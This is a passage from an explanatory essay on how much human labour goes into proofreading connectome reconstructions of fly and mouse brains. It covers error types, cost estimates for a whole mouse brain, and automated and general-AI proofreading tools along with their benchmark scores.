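A labour saving is only meaningful if both methods give the same result. By one test, FlyWire's result is very good. Dorkenwald and colleagues put 826 randomly chosen neurons from the central brain through another round of proofreading and compared each neuron before and after. The reviewers did not know which neurons were there to measure quality. The team used the F1 score, which combines precision P (how much of the reconstructed volume really belongs to the neuron) with recall R (how much of the neuron's true volume the reconstruction contains):

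F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average score was 99.2 percent. If the only errors were missing pieces, a neuron with that score would lack 1.6 percent of its volume.

That is much weaker evidence about the wiring. A fly neuron has a thick backbone and many thin twigs, and the twigs hold most of its receiving sites but little of its volume. FlyWire's proofreaders concentrated on backbones and added twigs mainly when they came across them. If the extra round of proofreading also missed a twig, the twig was absent from both versions, so the score did not count it as an error.

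Connectivity completeness measures the loss better. FlyWire's two attachment rates put it at about 42 percent, close to the male fly's 40.1.

Strong connections survive this loss better than weak ones. In 2020, Dorkenwald and colleagues had an expert examine 612 randomly chosen synapses, and estimated from the results that proofreading would capture 44.6 percent of synapses at both ends. If each synapse independently has a 55.4 percent chance of being lost, a connection of three synapses has a 0.554³, or 17 percent, chance of losing all of them, so 83 percent of such connections keep at least one synapse in the map. For connections of ten synapses, 99.7 percent do.

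A connection that leaves a trace may still be excluded, because FlyWire's main analyses require at least five detected synapses. Under the same assumptions, a true connection of ten synapses would keep between four and five on average, and only about 49 percent of such connections would reach the threshold, compared with 98 percent of those with 20 synapses. Assuming that synapses are lost independently is also generous, since a lost twig takes all of its synapses with it, and several may come from the same partner.

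Hand tracers have made more complete maps, though of much smaller brains. For *The connectome of an insect brain*, researchers traced the 3,016 neurons of a fly larva's brain, mostly by hand, and linked 75 percent of the annotated synaptic sites to a neuron. The two projects counted sites differently, so the percentages are only loosely comparable.

Bringing FlyWire up to that level would take much more human labour. According to Dorkenwald and colleagues, raising the share of attached receiving sites from 44.7 to 50 percent would mean proofreading more than 700,000 further fragments, which would take nearly 8 person-years at an average of one edit per fragment. Reaching 75 percent at the same rate would take about 44 person-years, more than the whole project has taken so far, and the gain per person-year would probably fall as the remaining fragments got smaller.

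If the 11.2 hours of hand tracing already includes the twigs, the labour saving would then fall from a factor of 24 to about 10. If hand tracers would have skipped the twigs too, the original comparison is closer to fair. Dorkenwald and colleagues think further proofreading cannot improve twig attachment much, and expect gains to come from better images, alignment and software.

### What a neuron costs

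Costs have fallen too, but the available figures don't isolate the cost of labour. By one estimate, the cost per neuron fell 165-fold, from about 16,500 dollars for the first worm map to about 100 dollars for recent work on young zebrafish. At the earlier rate, the worm's 300 neurons cost about 5 million dollars, or more than 400,000 dollars for each of the 12 person-years of labour, so most of that cannot be the tracers' pay. The figure probably includes equipment, computing and overheads, or is adjusted for inflation.

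The zebrafish figure raises a similar problem. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreading, $100 would pay for ten hours of work, about twenty times as long as FlyWire's proofreaders spent on a neuron. A zebrafish neuron may be harder to correct than a fly neuron, but the figure may also include the cost of imaging and computing.

The cost of proofreading depends heavily on wages. At $10 an hour, proofreading in FlyWire cost less than $5 per neuron. At an assumed $50 an hour, for example for laboratory staff, it would have cost about $24. Hours are therefore better than dollars for measuring what AI did.

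### How much of the saving came from AI?

Better microscopes explain little of the gap between hand tracing and FlyWire, because both used the same images. But without the custom microscopes described in *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, there would have been no images of the whole brain to trace, by hand or automatically. The microscopes imaged each section about 40 times as fast as a conventional one, and photographed 7,050 sections.

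FlyWire needed less labour than the hemibrain even though its images were harder to segment. The hemibrain's voxels measured 8 nanometres in every direction, while FlyWire's sections were 40 nanometres thick and had more defects. FlyWire also used the older kind of segmentation network, which detects boundaries. Dorkenwald and colleagues credit computational advances with compensating for the disadvantages of FlyWire's images.

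Some of those advances came in steps before segmentation. Misaligned sections were so common in the published version of FlyWire's images that they were the main cause of the software's errors. The team trained a neural network to realign the images, which made the segmentation more accurate. This part of the saving is due to AI, even though it didn't come from recognising neurons.

The editing software is mostly ordinary engineering. To separate two neurons, a proofreader clicks a point on each side of the false join, and a standard algorithm finds the weakest place to cut. FlyWire stores each neuron in small blocks, so the computer recalculates only the changed part. In tests by Dorkenwald and colleagues in 2020, a join took a median of 0.9 seconds and a cut took 1.8. Systems that load the whole neuron are more than ten times slower. If every edit had taken ten times as long to process,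 proofreaders would have waited an extra 8 to 16 seconds per edit, which is 11 to 21 percent of the 79 seconds. The software's speed therefore explains only a small part of the 24-fold saving. The software also lets many people work on one map at once, which allows more proofreaders to take part but doesn't reduce the total hours of work.

Xu and colleagues estimate that ordinary software had already made hand tracing at least ten times faster. The 170-fold saving over paper and pens combines that gain with a later one from AI, so crediting AI with all of it would overstate AI's contribution by about ten times.

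Outsourcing and volunteers changed who did the work and who paid for it. By FlyWire's count, seventeen volunteers proofread 16,316 neurons, about 12 percent of the final number. Their work lowered the project's wage bill, but the estimate of 33 person-years still includes it because their edits are in the log with everyone else's.

The engineers' labour is harder to count because the 33 person-years leaves it out. Princeton's team included more than a dozen people who wrote software or trained networks. If ten of them had each spent three years on the project, that would have added 30 person-years and nearly doubled its labour. The saving over hand tracing would then be about 12-fold instead of 24-fold. Much of that effort is reusable, though, and researchers have already applied FlyWire's technology to pieces of mammalian brain more than 50 times the volume of a fly's brain.

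## Why do people still have to correct the software?

Most of the human labour in FlyWire came after the software had finished tracing. The software makes few mistakes for the amount of fibre it covers, but neurons are long enough to contain several each, and nobody knows beforehand where the mistakes are. Stephen Plaza managed the fly connectome team at Janelia while it was correcting Google's segmentation of the hemibrain. Plaza (2019) wrote at the time that some neurons looked perfect and others had large false joins or breaks, and that even a neuron with no obvious errors was hard to trust without extensive checking. People therefore have to check even the neurons that the software traced correctly.

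### Longer neurons collect more errors

If errors fall at random along a fibre, the number to expect on one neuron is roughly

errors ≈ path length / run length

and the chance that the neuron has no error at all is e^(−path length / run length).

The average neuron in the fly's optic lobes has 0.69 millimetres of fibre. Mouse neurons are much longer. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports an axon of 18.9 millimetres from MICrONS, the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. It is the longest axon the project has reconstructed from an excitatory neuron, the kind that makes its partners more likely to fire. If software reached a run length of 1.1 millimetres on both animals, as flood-filling networks did on zebra finch tissue, the fly neuron would have 0.6 errors on average and the mouse axon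 17. About half of fly neurons of that length would have no errors, compared with one in 30 million mouse axons of 18.9 millimetres. For nine in ten of those mouse axons to have no errors, the run length would have to be about 180 millimetres, more than 160 times as long.

The formula is a rule of thumb. Expected run length gives long pieces extra weight, so a long axon can have about twice as many breaks as the formula predicts.

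Proofreaders' edits show the effect of length more directly. FlyWire's proofreaders made about 22 edits per neuron, and the average neuron in the map has 1.07 millimetres of fibre, so they made about 20 edits per millimetre. At that rate, the 18.9-millimetre mouse axon would need about 380. Bae and colleagues report 100 to 1,000 edits per axon, with more on the more extensive ones. Length alone therefore explains much of why a mouse neuron needs so much more correction than a fly neuron.

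Twenty edits per millimetre is also far more than a run length of 1.1 millimetres would suggest. One bad patch can take several edits to repair, so edits don't correspond exactly to errors, but the gap is too wide for a benchmark's run length to predict how much work a real map will need.

Errors are also concentrated in the thinnest fibres. In the mouse, Bae and colleagues compared the software's tracings of dendrites with proofread versions and found that it had assigned 99 percent of the incoming synapses to the right cell. The software usually did well on thicker axons too, including those of inhibitory neurons, which make their partners less likely to fire. The most time-consuming task for proofreaders was extending the thin axons of excitatory neurons.

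In the mouse, people mostly have to repair only the sending side of each connection, the axon. In one example, proofreaders corrected the axon of a neuron near the surface of the cortex and found 1,412 outgoing synapses. Of these, 1,053 led to an object with a single cell body, although nobody had needed to correct most of the receiving cells. The other 359 ended on orphan fragments. In the fly, the receiving side stays incomplete.

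### Why a merge costs more than a split

A split leaves a gap in the map, but a merge adds connections that don't exist. FlyWire counts a connection between two neurons only if it has at least five synapses, which gives some protection against scattered mistakes but much less against merges. A piece of axon attached to the wrong cell brings all its synapses with it, so the false connection can look strong.

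In the uncorrected mouse data, more than 10,000 pairs of excitatory neurons seemed to share four or more synapses. According to *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*, a program that searches for merge errors rejected about 97 percent of these pairs. People did not check every pair, but if the program is even roughly right, almost all of these apparently strong connections were false, and a scientist looking for the strongest connections in the uncorrected map would mostly have found segmentation errors.

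Merges can also make whole cells unusable. The software's first version of the mouse map contained 7,050 objects that together held 17,753 neurons, about 2.5 each. Nobody could analyse those neurons until the team separated them.

Merges are harder to find as well. A split leaves two objects that touch, so the software can list the places where objects touch and show a person the likely errors. A merge leaves a single object with nothing to mark the false join, so the proofreader has to notice that the shape is wrong, perhaps because it has two cell bodies or because an axon seems to sprout from the side of another cell's dendrite. They then have to find where the two cells meet and divide the object without cutting off any real branches.

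Teams prefer a cautious joining threshold because merges take much longer to repair than splits. Suppose a lower threshold would remove 100 splits but add 5 merges. If a split takes two minutes to repair and a merge takes an hour, the change would save 200 minutes of work but add 300. A cautious threshold therefore leaves people with many quick repairs instead of a few slow ones.

A team can also repair only the splits that cut off the most synapses and stop when the money runs out, which leaves an incomplete map whose connections are mostly real. Leaving merges in place is much riskier, because nothing in the map shows which connections are false.

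### Errors that begin in the images

Better software can't recover tissue that the microscope never imaged. Bae and colleagues cut their mouse tissue into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and staff worked in shifts around the clock so that someone could stop the machine if it was about to lose several sections in a row. They still lost consecutive sections twice, once because the film that held them was damaged and once because the knife bumped the block. The team decided not to reconstruct the first 7,931 sections, which contained these losses and made up more than a quarter of the total.

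The team lost only about 0.1 percent of the sections in the part they kept, and never two in a row. Folds were the main cause of errors there. A fold in a section hides the tissue inside it and pushes the tissue on either side out of place. The team trained neural networks to move the displaced tissue back, but the networks couldn't restore what the fold had hidden. The team did not attempt segmentation where tissue was missing from several sections or the alignment was too poor, so every fibre that crosses such a place is broken there.

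Suppose a fold hides the same spot in four successive sections, so that the visible images on either side are 200 nanometres apart. An axon 100 nanometres wide that runs at 45 degrees to the sections will reappear 200 nanometres to one side, twice its width. In tightly packed brain tissue, other axons of the same thickness will lie within that distance, and any of them could be its continuation. The images next to the gap don't contain enough information for any algorithm to choose between them.

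A person can often solve the problem by following the candidate fibres further from the gap. One may lead back to a different cell body, and another may turn out to be a dendrite. If every candidate but one already has a partner across the gap, the last one is probably the match. Following several fibres to repair one takes time, and sometimes the evidence still isn't enough.

### What proofreaders do

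At Janelia, the team working on the male fly repeated the same sequence of steps for the right side of the brain, the left side and the nerve cord as each set of images became available. According to Berg and colleagues, proofreaders first attached loose cell bodies to their main axons. A fly neuron's cell body sits at the end of a thin fibre, and if that fibre is broken in the reconstruction, the cell body is separated from the rest of the neuron.

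The next task was cleaving, in which proofreaders remove false merges. For each object with enough synapses to matter, they decided whether its whole shape could belong to one neuron. If not, they split it along the boundaries of its supervoxels, the small pieces the software had built it from. Cleaving needs the broadest judgement of all the tasks, because someone who doesn't know what a fly neuron normally looks like may miss a false merge.

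Focused proofreading repairs splits. The software proposes two objects and a place where they might join, and the proofreader answers yes or no. According to Huang and colleagues, most proposals are pairs whose scores fell slightly below the threshold for automatic joining. The proofreader only has to judge whether a membrane separates the two objects at that spot or the inside of one continues into the other.

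Only about 20 percent of the proposed joins in the male fly were correct, so proofreaders rejected about four for every one they accepted. Most of their decisions therefore confirmed that the software had correctly kept two objects separate. If each decision took 30 seconds, repairing one split would take about two and a half minutes.

Orphan linking comes last, and proofreaders do it without a proposed match. They receive a loose fragment and look for where it belongs, if the images show it, and may have to check every place where it touches something else. A proofreader completes about 200 of these tasks a day, or one every 2.4 minutes in an eight-hour day. Teams start with the fragments that have the most synapses, because those add the most to the map.

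Nobody checks every fragment because it would take too long. At 200 fragments a day and 250 working days a year, looking once at each of the 84.6 million orphan fragments left in the male fly map would take about 1,700 person-years, nearly 40 times the labour that went into the whole map. Even the roughly one million unexamined fragments with 10 to 100 synaptic connections would take 20 person-years.

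FlyWire's professional proofreaders also worked from large pieces to small ones, as Dorkenwald and colleagues describe. They started with objects in the central brain that contained a cell nucleus, extended each as far as possible and removed everything that didn't belong to it. They then took the remaining objects in order of synapse count, down to 100 synapses, and finally any others with at least one connection of 15 or more synapses. The labour a map takes depends heavily on where its makers set these limits.

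Proofreaders sometimes disagree, but there is little evidence on how often. Huang and colleagues had people review 2,000 joins that a program had proposed for orphan fragments. One proofreader marked the joins that were clearly correct. A second then examined only the rest, and both judged each of those correct, incorrect or impossible to tell from the images. Huang and colleagues report some variability between the two, but because the second proofreader saw only the doubtful joins, the test can't show how often two proofreaders would disagree in ordinary work.

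Proofreaders can answer "impossible to tell" because the images cannot confirm an answer for some fragments. A program meant to replace proofreaders, if trained on their decisions, will therefore learn from guesses as well as facts.

### Mouse and human tissue

Thomas Macrina, a MICrONS researcher, estimated that correcting the local axon of one pyramidal neuron in that project's data takes about 40 person-hours. Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and their axons are among the hardest fibres to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues, who got the estimate from Macrina, put the direct cost at about $400 per neuron with outsourced labour, and say a laboratory buying the work as a service may pay $500 to $1,000.

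The 40 hours are consistent with the project's other records. Bae and colleagues report that a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week, so 40 hours is enough for about 500, in the middle of the range they report for one axon. A fly neuron in FlyWire took an average of 28 minutes, so the mouse axon takes about 85 times as long. It needs about 23 times as many edits, and each takes four to six minutes, compared with 79 seconds in the fly. Proofreaders probably spend some of the extra time per edit searching along the axon for the next break.

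Proofreaders had corrected the axons of 1,433 mouse neurons by September 2024 and of more than 1,700 by January 2025. That is about 2 percent of the 84,035 neurons that the software and the team had separated into individual cells. The corrected cells vary in completeness. For one study, proofreaders followed every branch of 85 excitatory neurons, while for another they corrected only the dendrites of 1,188. MICrONS also gives a figure of more than 200,000 cells, which counts every cell in the volume, including many that aren't neurons, whether or not anyone has proofread it.

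If each of the 1,700 axons took 40 hours, the total would be 34 person-years, slightly more than FlyWire needed for all 139,255 neurons of the fly's brain. The remaining 82,000 or so neurons would take about 1,650 person-years at the same rate. Nobody is trying to do that by hand, but a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health lets scientists request corrections to the cells they need.

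Scientists who use the data have to work within these limits. *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture* reports how often neurons in one layer of the cortex connect to each other, using only the 189 cells whose axons and dendrites had both passed manual proofreading. Among those cells, 13,458 pairs were within a tenth of a millimetre of each other, and 872 of these pairs were connected. This was enough to calculate an average connection rate, but the team had to leave out most of the neurons in the volume to get one they could trust.

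Newer work needs less correction. Macrina reported that the axons of pyramidal neurons in a more recent set of images, from the mouse hippocampus, took about a fifth as much proofreading. Both the imaging and the reconstruction software improved between the two projects, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The 40-hour figure comes from one set of images with many folds, and on that evidence it might fall to about eight hours in a new set.

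Proofreading of human tissue is at an earlier stage. The largest sample, H01, is about a cubic millimetre of the temporal lobe and contains about 16,000 neurons. Researchers had fully proofread 104 neurons at its first release, and Zanichelli and colleagues still gave the number as about 100 in September 2025. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. This is far less than 40 hours, but it doesn't show that human neurons are easier to proofread. H01 is a thin slab, so axons soon leave the tissue and reviewers have less of each cell to correct.

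### A whole mouse brain

At 40 hours each, correcting a mouse's 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million person-years.

Scaling up an earlier project by volume gives a similar total. In 2019, researchers mapped a block of mouse cortex measuring 90 by 90 by 60 micrometres with 4,000 person-hours of work, most of it spent correcting the software. At that rate, a mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would take about 1.9 million person-years.

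Both totals are best read as upper bounds, because they treat the entire brain as cortex. About 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and most of those are very small. If each of them took 28 minutes to correct, like a fly neuron, and the other 18 million took 40 hours each, the total would fall to about 370,000 person-years. Many of those 18 million are also easier to correct than a pyramidal cell, which would lower the total further.

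However, the 40 hours cover only the local part of an axon, and some axons run from the cortex to the lower end of the spine. For those cells, 40 hours is too low, so the upper bound is not strict.

*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by Jefferis and colleagues for the British research charity Wellcome, estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, or 2.9 hours per neuron. If the cerebellar neurons took 28 minutes each, the others would average almost ten hours, which is plausible for a mixture of pyramidal neurons and simpler cells.

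| Assumption | Hours per neuron | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron takes as long as a cortical pyramidal cell | 40 | 1,400,000 |
| Cerebellar neurons take as long as fly neurons, the rest take 40 hours | 10.6 | 370,000 |
| Wellcome's estimate | 2.9 | 100,000 |
| Every neuron takes as long as a fly neuron | 0.47 | 17,000 |

Estimates of the cost are less consistent. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts the Wellcome report's figures and puts proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion over 7 to 15 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* takes the same range from the report. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, a non-profit developing a method meant to avoid most proofreading, says that proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the total cost. Payne also lists $1.1 billion for imaging, alignment and segmentation, which makes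 proofreading's share 86 percent at the bottom of the range and 95 percent at the top.

Different wage assumptions may explain much of the disagreement about cost. A total of $7 billion to $21 billion for 200 million hours of work comes to $35 to $105 an hour. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume, the same work would cost $2 billion. They cite the same Wellcome report for a total of "upwards of $1 billion", which is compatible with the higher range but suggests a much lower cost.

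Wellcome recommends aiming for a map of the whole mouse brain within 10 to 15 years. Finishing 100,000 person-years of proofreading in ten years would take 10,000 people working full time, compared with the 29 who corrected the male fly map. Wellcome's report concludes that manual proofreading has to be reduced and calls for investment in technology to reduce it.

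## Can the correction itself be automated?

Software can now make many of the corrections that proofreaders used to make. It is fairly good at joining pieces of the same neuron but much weaker at detecting where segmentation has fused two neurons. Most of the training data came from proofreaders, because projects record every correction and a network can learn from those records.

### Learning from past decisions

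Focused proofreading suits machine learning because every task has a yes-or-no answer. Huang and colleagues at Janelia built a program called Autoproof to do it. They trained its network on 40,000 human decisions about the male fly and tested it on 20,000 others.

The network receives a cube of the image about one micrometre on each side, centred on the spot where two fragments might join, with two extra channels marking which voxels belong to each fragment. Huang and colleagues also tried adding other evidence. One program assessed the combined shape of the two fragments over a region almost ten micrometres across. Another compared their synaptic partners, since two pieces of one neuron should have similar inputs and outputs. A further channel marked nearby synapses, because annotators had noticed that real nerve endings often lie at a synapse, while a fragment that stops anywhere else has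 often broken off. These additions improved the results only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the small cube of image.

More than 90 percent of the joins Autoproof proposed were right (its precision), and it found 90 percent of the true ones (its recall). About 4,000 of the 20,000 test decisions were true joins. Autoproof found 3,600 of these and, at 90 percent precision, also proposed 400 false ones. Proofreaders who checked only its 4,000 proposals would do 20 percent of the work and get 90 percent of the joins. They would reject the false ones, so no new merge errors would enter the map.

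At an assumed 30 seconds per decision, the checking would take 33 hours instead of 167, but cleaving and orphan linking would still have to be done. If focused proofreading took a third of a project's labour, for example, the total would fall by only 27 percent.

The training data also took labour to produce. Half of the 40,000 training examples were true joins, and only one decision in five is a join, so people must have made about 100,000 decisions to supply that many joins, or roughly 830 hours of work at the same speed. A big project can easily spare that time, but a small one would prefer a network trained on somebody else's map. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested whether Autoproof works on a different set of images, and said this was their next goal.

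RoboEM, published in 2024, repairs splits differently. Its network steers through a fibre, keeping clear of the membranes, and can continue past the point where the segmentation stopped. According to Huang and colleagues, it improved the segmentation of mammalian tissue.

### Joins that nobody checks

Huang and colleagues then let Autoproof make joins without a person's approval. They ran it on the roughly one million orphan fragments in the male fly that had 10 to 100 synaptic connections and nobody had examined. For each fragment, the software listed the proofread neurons that touched it, and the network scored each contact. The team accepted the 200,000 joins that scored above a strict threshold.

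At 200 orphans a day, a proofreader would have needed 1,000 working days, or four person-years, to make the same joins. Yet the joins raised the map's connectivity completeness by only 1.3 percentage points.

The gain was small because the fragments were small. Each added an average of about 12 receiving sites and 1.5 sending sites, for totals of 2.4 million and 309,000. The whole map has 312 million receiving sites and 46 million sending sites, so the attached shares rose by about 0.8 and 0.7 percentage points, respectively. Completeness is roughly the product of the two shares, which are 0.42 for receiving sites and 0.94 for sending sites. The expected gain is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.42, or about one percentage point, close to the reported figure.

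Autoproof also did not save the project those four person-years of labour. Nobody was going to examine those fragments by hand, so without it the team would have spent the same 44 person-years and released a slightly less complete map.

About 800,000 of the fragments remained unattached. The network's predictions were uncertain for some of them. Others may have touched only other orphans, which the program excluded as possible partners.

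The team chose the threshold after auditing 2,000 proposed joins, and expected fewer than 3 percent of the accepted ones to be wrong. That could mean up to 6,000 false joins. Each would give a neuron about a dozen receiving sites that belong to another cell, which does little harm to a neuron with thousands. The same error rate would be much more serious for large fragments, where a false join can fuse two whole neurons.

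### Judging the shape of a neuron

A one-micrometre cube sometimes doesn't contain enough evidence to decide whether two pieces belong together, but the shape they would make can help. If joining an axon to one neighbour gives a smooth fibre and joining it to another gives a hairpin bend, the first join is more likely to be right.

PATHFINDER, which researchers at Google and Janelia released in 2025, applies this idea to a whole block of tissue. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. PATHFINDER starts with a segmentation that deliberately leaves neurons in many small pieces, and identifies ways neighbouring pieces could fit together. A network called SHAPE then scores how plausible each assembled shape is as part of a real neuron.

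SHAPE's input is a cloud of 8,192 points on the surface of the assembled piece, within 10 micrometres of a central point. It doesn't use the images. The developers trained it on pieces of proofread axons, as examples of plausible shapes, and on pieces of two different axons they had joined, as examples of implausible ones.

The program then searches for the best combination of joins, because one join can change whether another makes sense. Ten doubtful joins in one neighbourhood allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Changing the minimum score SHAPE accepts for a shape shifts the balance between splits and merges, as changing the joining threshold does in ordinary segmentation.

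PATHFINDER's developers report that it made about a tenth as many errors in axons as the best earlier methods, and that it could raise proofreading throughput by up to 84 times. The 84-fold figure comes from a comparison with earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain, not from timing people on the same tissue with and without the program. The test tissue was a block of mouse cortex in which people had already proofread every axon and dendrite. It was imaged using ion-beam milling and a microscope that scans many beams at once. MICrONS used a different imaging method, so some of the gain over earlier estimates may come from better images.

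An 84-fold gain would cut Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years to about 1,200, still 27 times the labour that went into the male fly. The test also covered only axons. People would still have to correct dendrites where necessary, check synapses and name cell types.

### Training on invented neurons

PATHFINDER's shape network improves with more training data, but proofread axons are scarce. Rieger and colleagues had 1,795 to train on, so they built MoGen, a network that generates artificial fragments of neurons. It starts with a random cloud of points and moves them step by step until they form a realistic surface. Januszewski and Rieger (2026) report in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that experts could not tell the generated fragments from real ones.

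For the test, MoGen generated 126 million examples of wrongly joined axons, and the team drew a tenth of SHAPE's implausible examples from them. Errors in the finished reconstruction fell 4.4 percent, from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre of axon, mostly because there were fewer merges. Rieger and colleagues estimate that this would save up to 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain.

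The 157 person-years also provide a check on the 84-fold claim. If proofreading time falls in proportion to errors, the 157 person-years saved are 4.4 percent of the labour left after PATHFINDER, which would total about 3,600 person-years. That is 28 times less than Wellcome's estimate. But merges take longer to repair than splits, so the time saved may be more than 4.4 percent, which would make the remaining total smaller and the gain larger.

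Counting errors gives a less favourable answer. If a cubic millimetre contains four kilometres of axon and the mouse brain is 500 times larger, 0.7595 errors per millimetre comes to about 1.5 billion errors across the whole brain. The 157 person-years then work out to only 16 seconds for each error that MoGen avoids. Edits took an average of 79 seconds each in FlyWire and several minutes each for mouse axons in MICrONS.

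| Basis of the estimate | Person-years left for a mouse brain | Reduction from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The 84-fold claim | 1,200 | 84-fold |
| Implied by MoGen's saving | 3,600 | 28-fold |
| Every axon error, at 79 seconds each | 17,000 | 6-fold |

The last row is probably too high in one respect, because no team would correct every error, and most errors cut off only a little of an axon. It is too low in another if mouse corrections stay as slow as they were in MICrONS. The 84-fold figure is best read as the top of a wide range. Even the low end would be a big improvement, but any estimate for a whole brain based on one small block of cortex is uncertain.

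### Finding merge errors

Autoproof and RoboEM repair splits, and PATHFINDER is designed to avoid both splits and merges while it assembles neurons. Finding merges that are already in a map is a separate problem.

NEURD, the program that rejected about 97 percent of the apparent strong connections in the uncorrected mouse data, corrects merges. It turns the surface of each neuron into a graph of branches and applies hand-written rules about how real branches behave. Such rules are easy to understand and need no training data, but they can fail on shapes their writers did not foresee.

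Neuroscientists already use NEURD in research. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* studied the connections from 148 neurons to many others. People cleaned and extended the axons of the 148, fully for 84 of them and partly for the other 64. They also cleaned those neurons' dendrites by hand, while NEURD cleaned the dendrites of the other neurons. This division of labour made sense because the mouse's dendrites mainly need merges removed, while its axons need long extensions that NEURD doesn't make.

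NEURD did badly in a small test by Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025), in *ConnectomeBench*. It only works on pieces that include the cell body, so it could run on only 14 of their merge-error examples, and they could not get it to identify the errors in any of them. Fourteen cases are too few to give a failure rate, but the test shows that a program useful on whole neurons can be of little help on the many pieces of axon that have no cell body attached.

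Researchers are still publishing new methods for the problem. *ContactCut* (November 2026) is, according to its full title, a framework for correcting false merges.

### General AI models

Autoproof and SHAPE each do one job. Brown and colleagues tested whether general AI models, the kind behind chatbots, could proofread without special training. They took examples from the edit histories of MICrONS and FlyWire and showed each model pictures of the fragments' surfaces from above, the side and the front, but not the microscope images.

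OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the tasks that involved splits and merges. The table shows its best score across the prompts the team tried, next to the scores of trained students.

| Task | o4-mini, fly | People, fly | o4-mini, mouse | People, mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should these two pieces be joined? | 75% | 84% | 79% | 90% |
| Which of two candidates, if either, should be joined? | 83% | 90% | 85% | 92% |
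| Does this piece contain a merge error? | 63% | 74% | 62% | 80% |
| Which of two pieces, if either, contains a merge error? | 74% | 84% | 70% | 80% |

On splits, o4-mini came within 7 to 12 points of the students. On the yes-or-no question about merges, it scored far below the students on the mouse and only modestly above chance (50 percent) on both animals.

But the human scores are a weak standard. The students rated only about 50 examples for each condition, so their true accuracy on fly merges could be anywhere from 62 to 86 percent. They also saw only the surface pictures, whereas a proofreader on a real project can look at the microscope images.

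Some of o4-mini's mistakes came from wrong assumptions that the researchers could see in its written reasoning. It often rejected a join because the new piece was not a thin extension or because there was a large gap between the pieces. In fact, the two halves of a broken fibre are often about the same size, and a large gap may only mean that some sections are missing. When the team added seven rules of thumb to the prompt, accuracy on the yes-or-no split task rose from 63 to 75 percent on the fly and from 68 to 79 percent on the mouse. The gain on the fly is better evidence that the rules generalize, because the team developed them from errors on mouse data. However, the same rules lowered o4-mini's score on the multiple-choice task for the fly from 83 to 79 percent.

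### A much larger training set

In June 2026 some of the same researchers released *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026), a far larger collection of 716,485 labelled examples, with more than 4.5 million images, from maps of mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. They trained one network, a vision transformer, on the surface shapes and the microscope images. They report that it matches human accuracy across the four species at correcting splits and identifying merges.

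People did not judge each example separately, although the team describes the examples as expert-labelled. An earlier release had about 401,000 examples. According to its description, roughly 224,000 were proofreaders' corrections, and the rest were controls that the team generated by rule. For example, a fragment that lay beside a genuine join but did not belong to it became an example of a wrong join, and a branching point in a proofread neuron became an example with no merge. The team also divided the tissue into 50-micrometre cubes and kept each cube's examples together, so that a network could not be tested on the same spot where it had trained.

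In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a version of the network that uses only microscope images reached a balanced accuracy of 94.2 percent on splits and 91.1 percent on merges. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases. About 90 percent of the test examples come from the mouse and the fly. Only 60 merge examples come from human tissue and 54 from zebrafish, so the evidence on merges is much weaker for those two species.

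A network that scores above 90 percent may still make too many errors to work without people, depending on what share of the candidate joins are true. Suppose a network is right 94 percent of the time on both true and false joins, and one in five candidates is a true join, as in the male fly. Out of 1,000 candidates, it would accept 188 of the 200 true joins and 48 of the 800 false ones, so about one in five of the joins it made would be a new merge error.

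The proportions are worse for merges. If 1 percent of 10,000 branching points are false and the network is right 91 percent of the time, it will flag 91 of the 100 real errors along with 891 correct branching points. A person would have to check all 982 and would find nothing wrong at about nine out of ten. That is still far fewer than 10,000, so such a network would save a lot of labour as a filter long before anyone could trust it alone.

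A team can also let the network act only when its confidence is high. This works if the network is well calibrated, meaning that about 95 percent of the joins it gives a 95 percent probability are correct. *ConnectomeBench2* reports good calibration on tissue like the training data. Accuracy and calibration can both get worse on unfamiliar data, though a measure of how much the new images differ from the training images predicts where this will happen.

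### Newer general models

Li and colleagues used the same collection to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, two of the stronger general models of mid-2026. Both companies have since released newer models. The two tested models were given the microscope images with the fragments tinted, so their scores are not comparable with o4-mini's. The team also gave three smaller open models extra training on a few thousand examples, and trained ordinary image networks on the same examples for comparison. All scores in the table are balanced accuracies.

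| Task | Best of the two general models, no examples | Same, with four examples | Best open model after training | Best image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse splits | 73% | 76% | 93% | 95% |
| Mouse merges | 68% | 68% | 85% | 86% |
| Fly splits | 65% | 74% | 87% | 90% |
| Fly merges | 57% | 68% | 80% | 80% |

Without special training, the general models did clearly better than chance but were well short of usable as proofreaders. Training on a few thousand examples made the open models much better, about level with networks built only for the task. Li and colleagues observe that on familiar tissue these small, task-specific networks are as good and cost less per image, so a general model has little advantage there.

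General models did better than image networks on merges in species missing from their training. After training on the mouse and fly, the best open model scored 77 percent on merges in human tissue, and the best image network scored 67. On the zebrafish, the scores were 83 and 75 percent. The two did about equally well on splits. If this holds up in larger tests, it will matter most to laboratories that are mapping a new animal and have few corrections of their own to train on.

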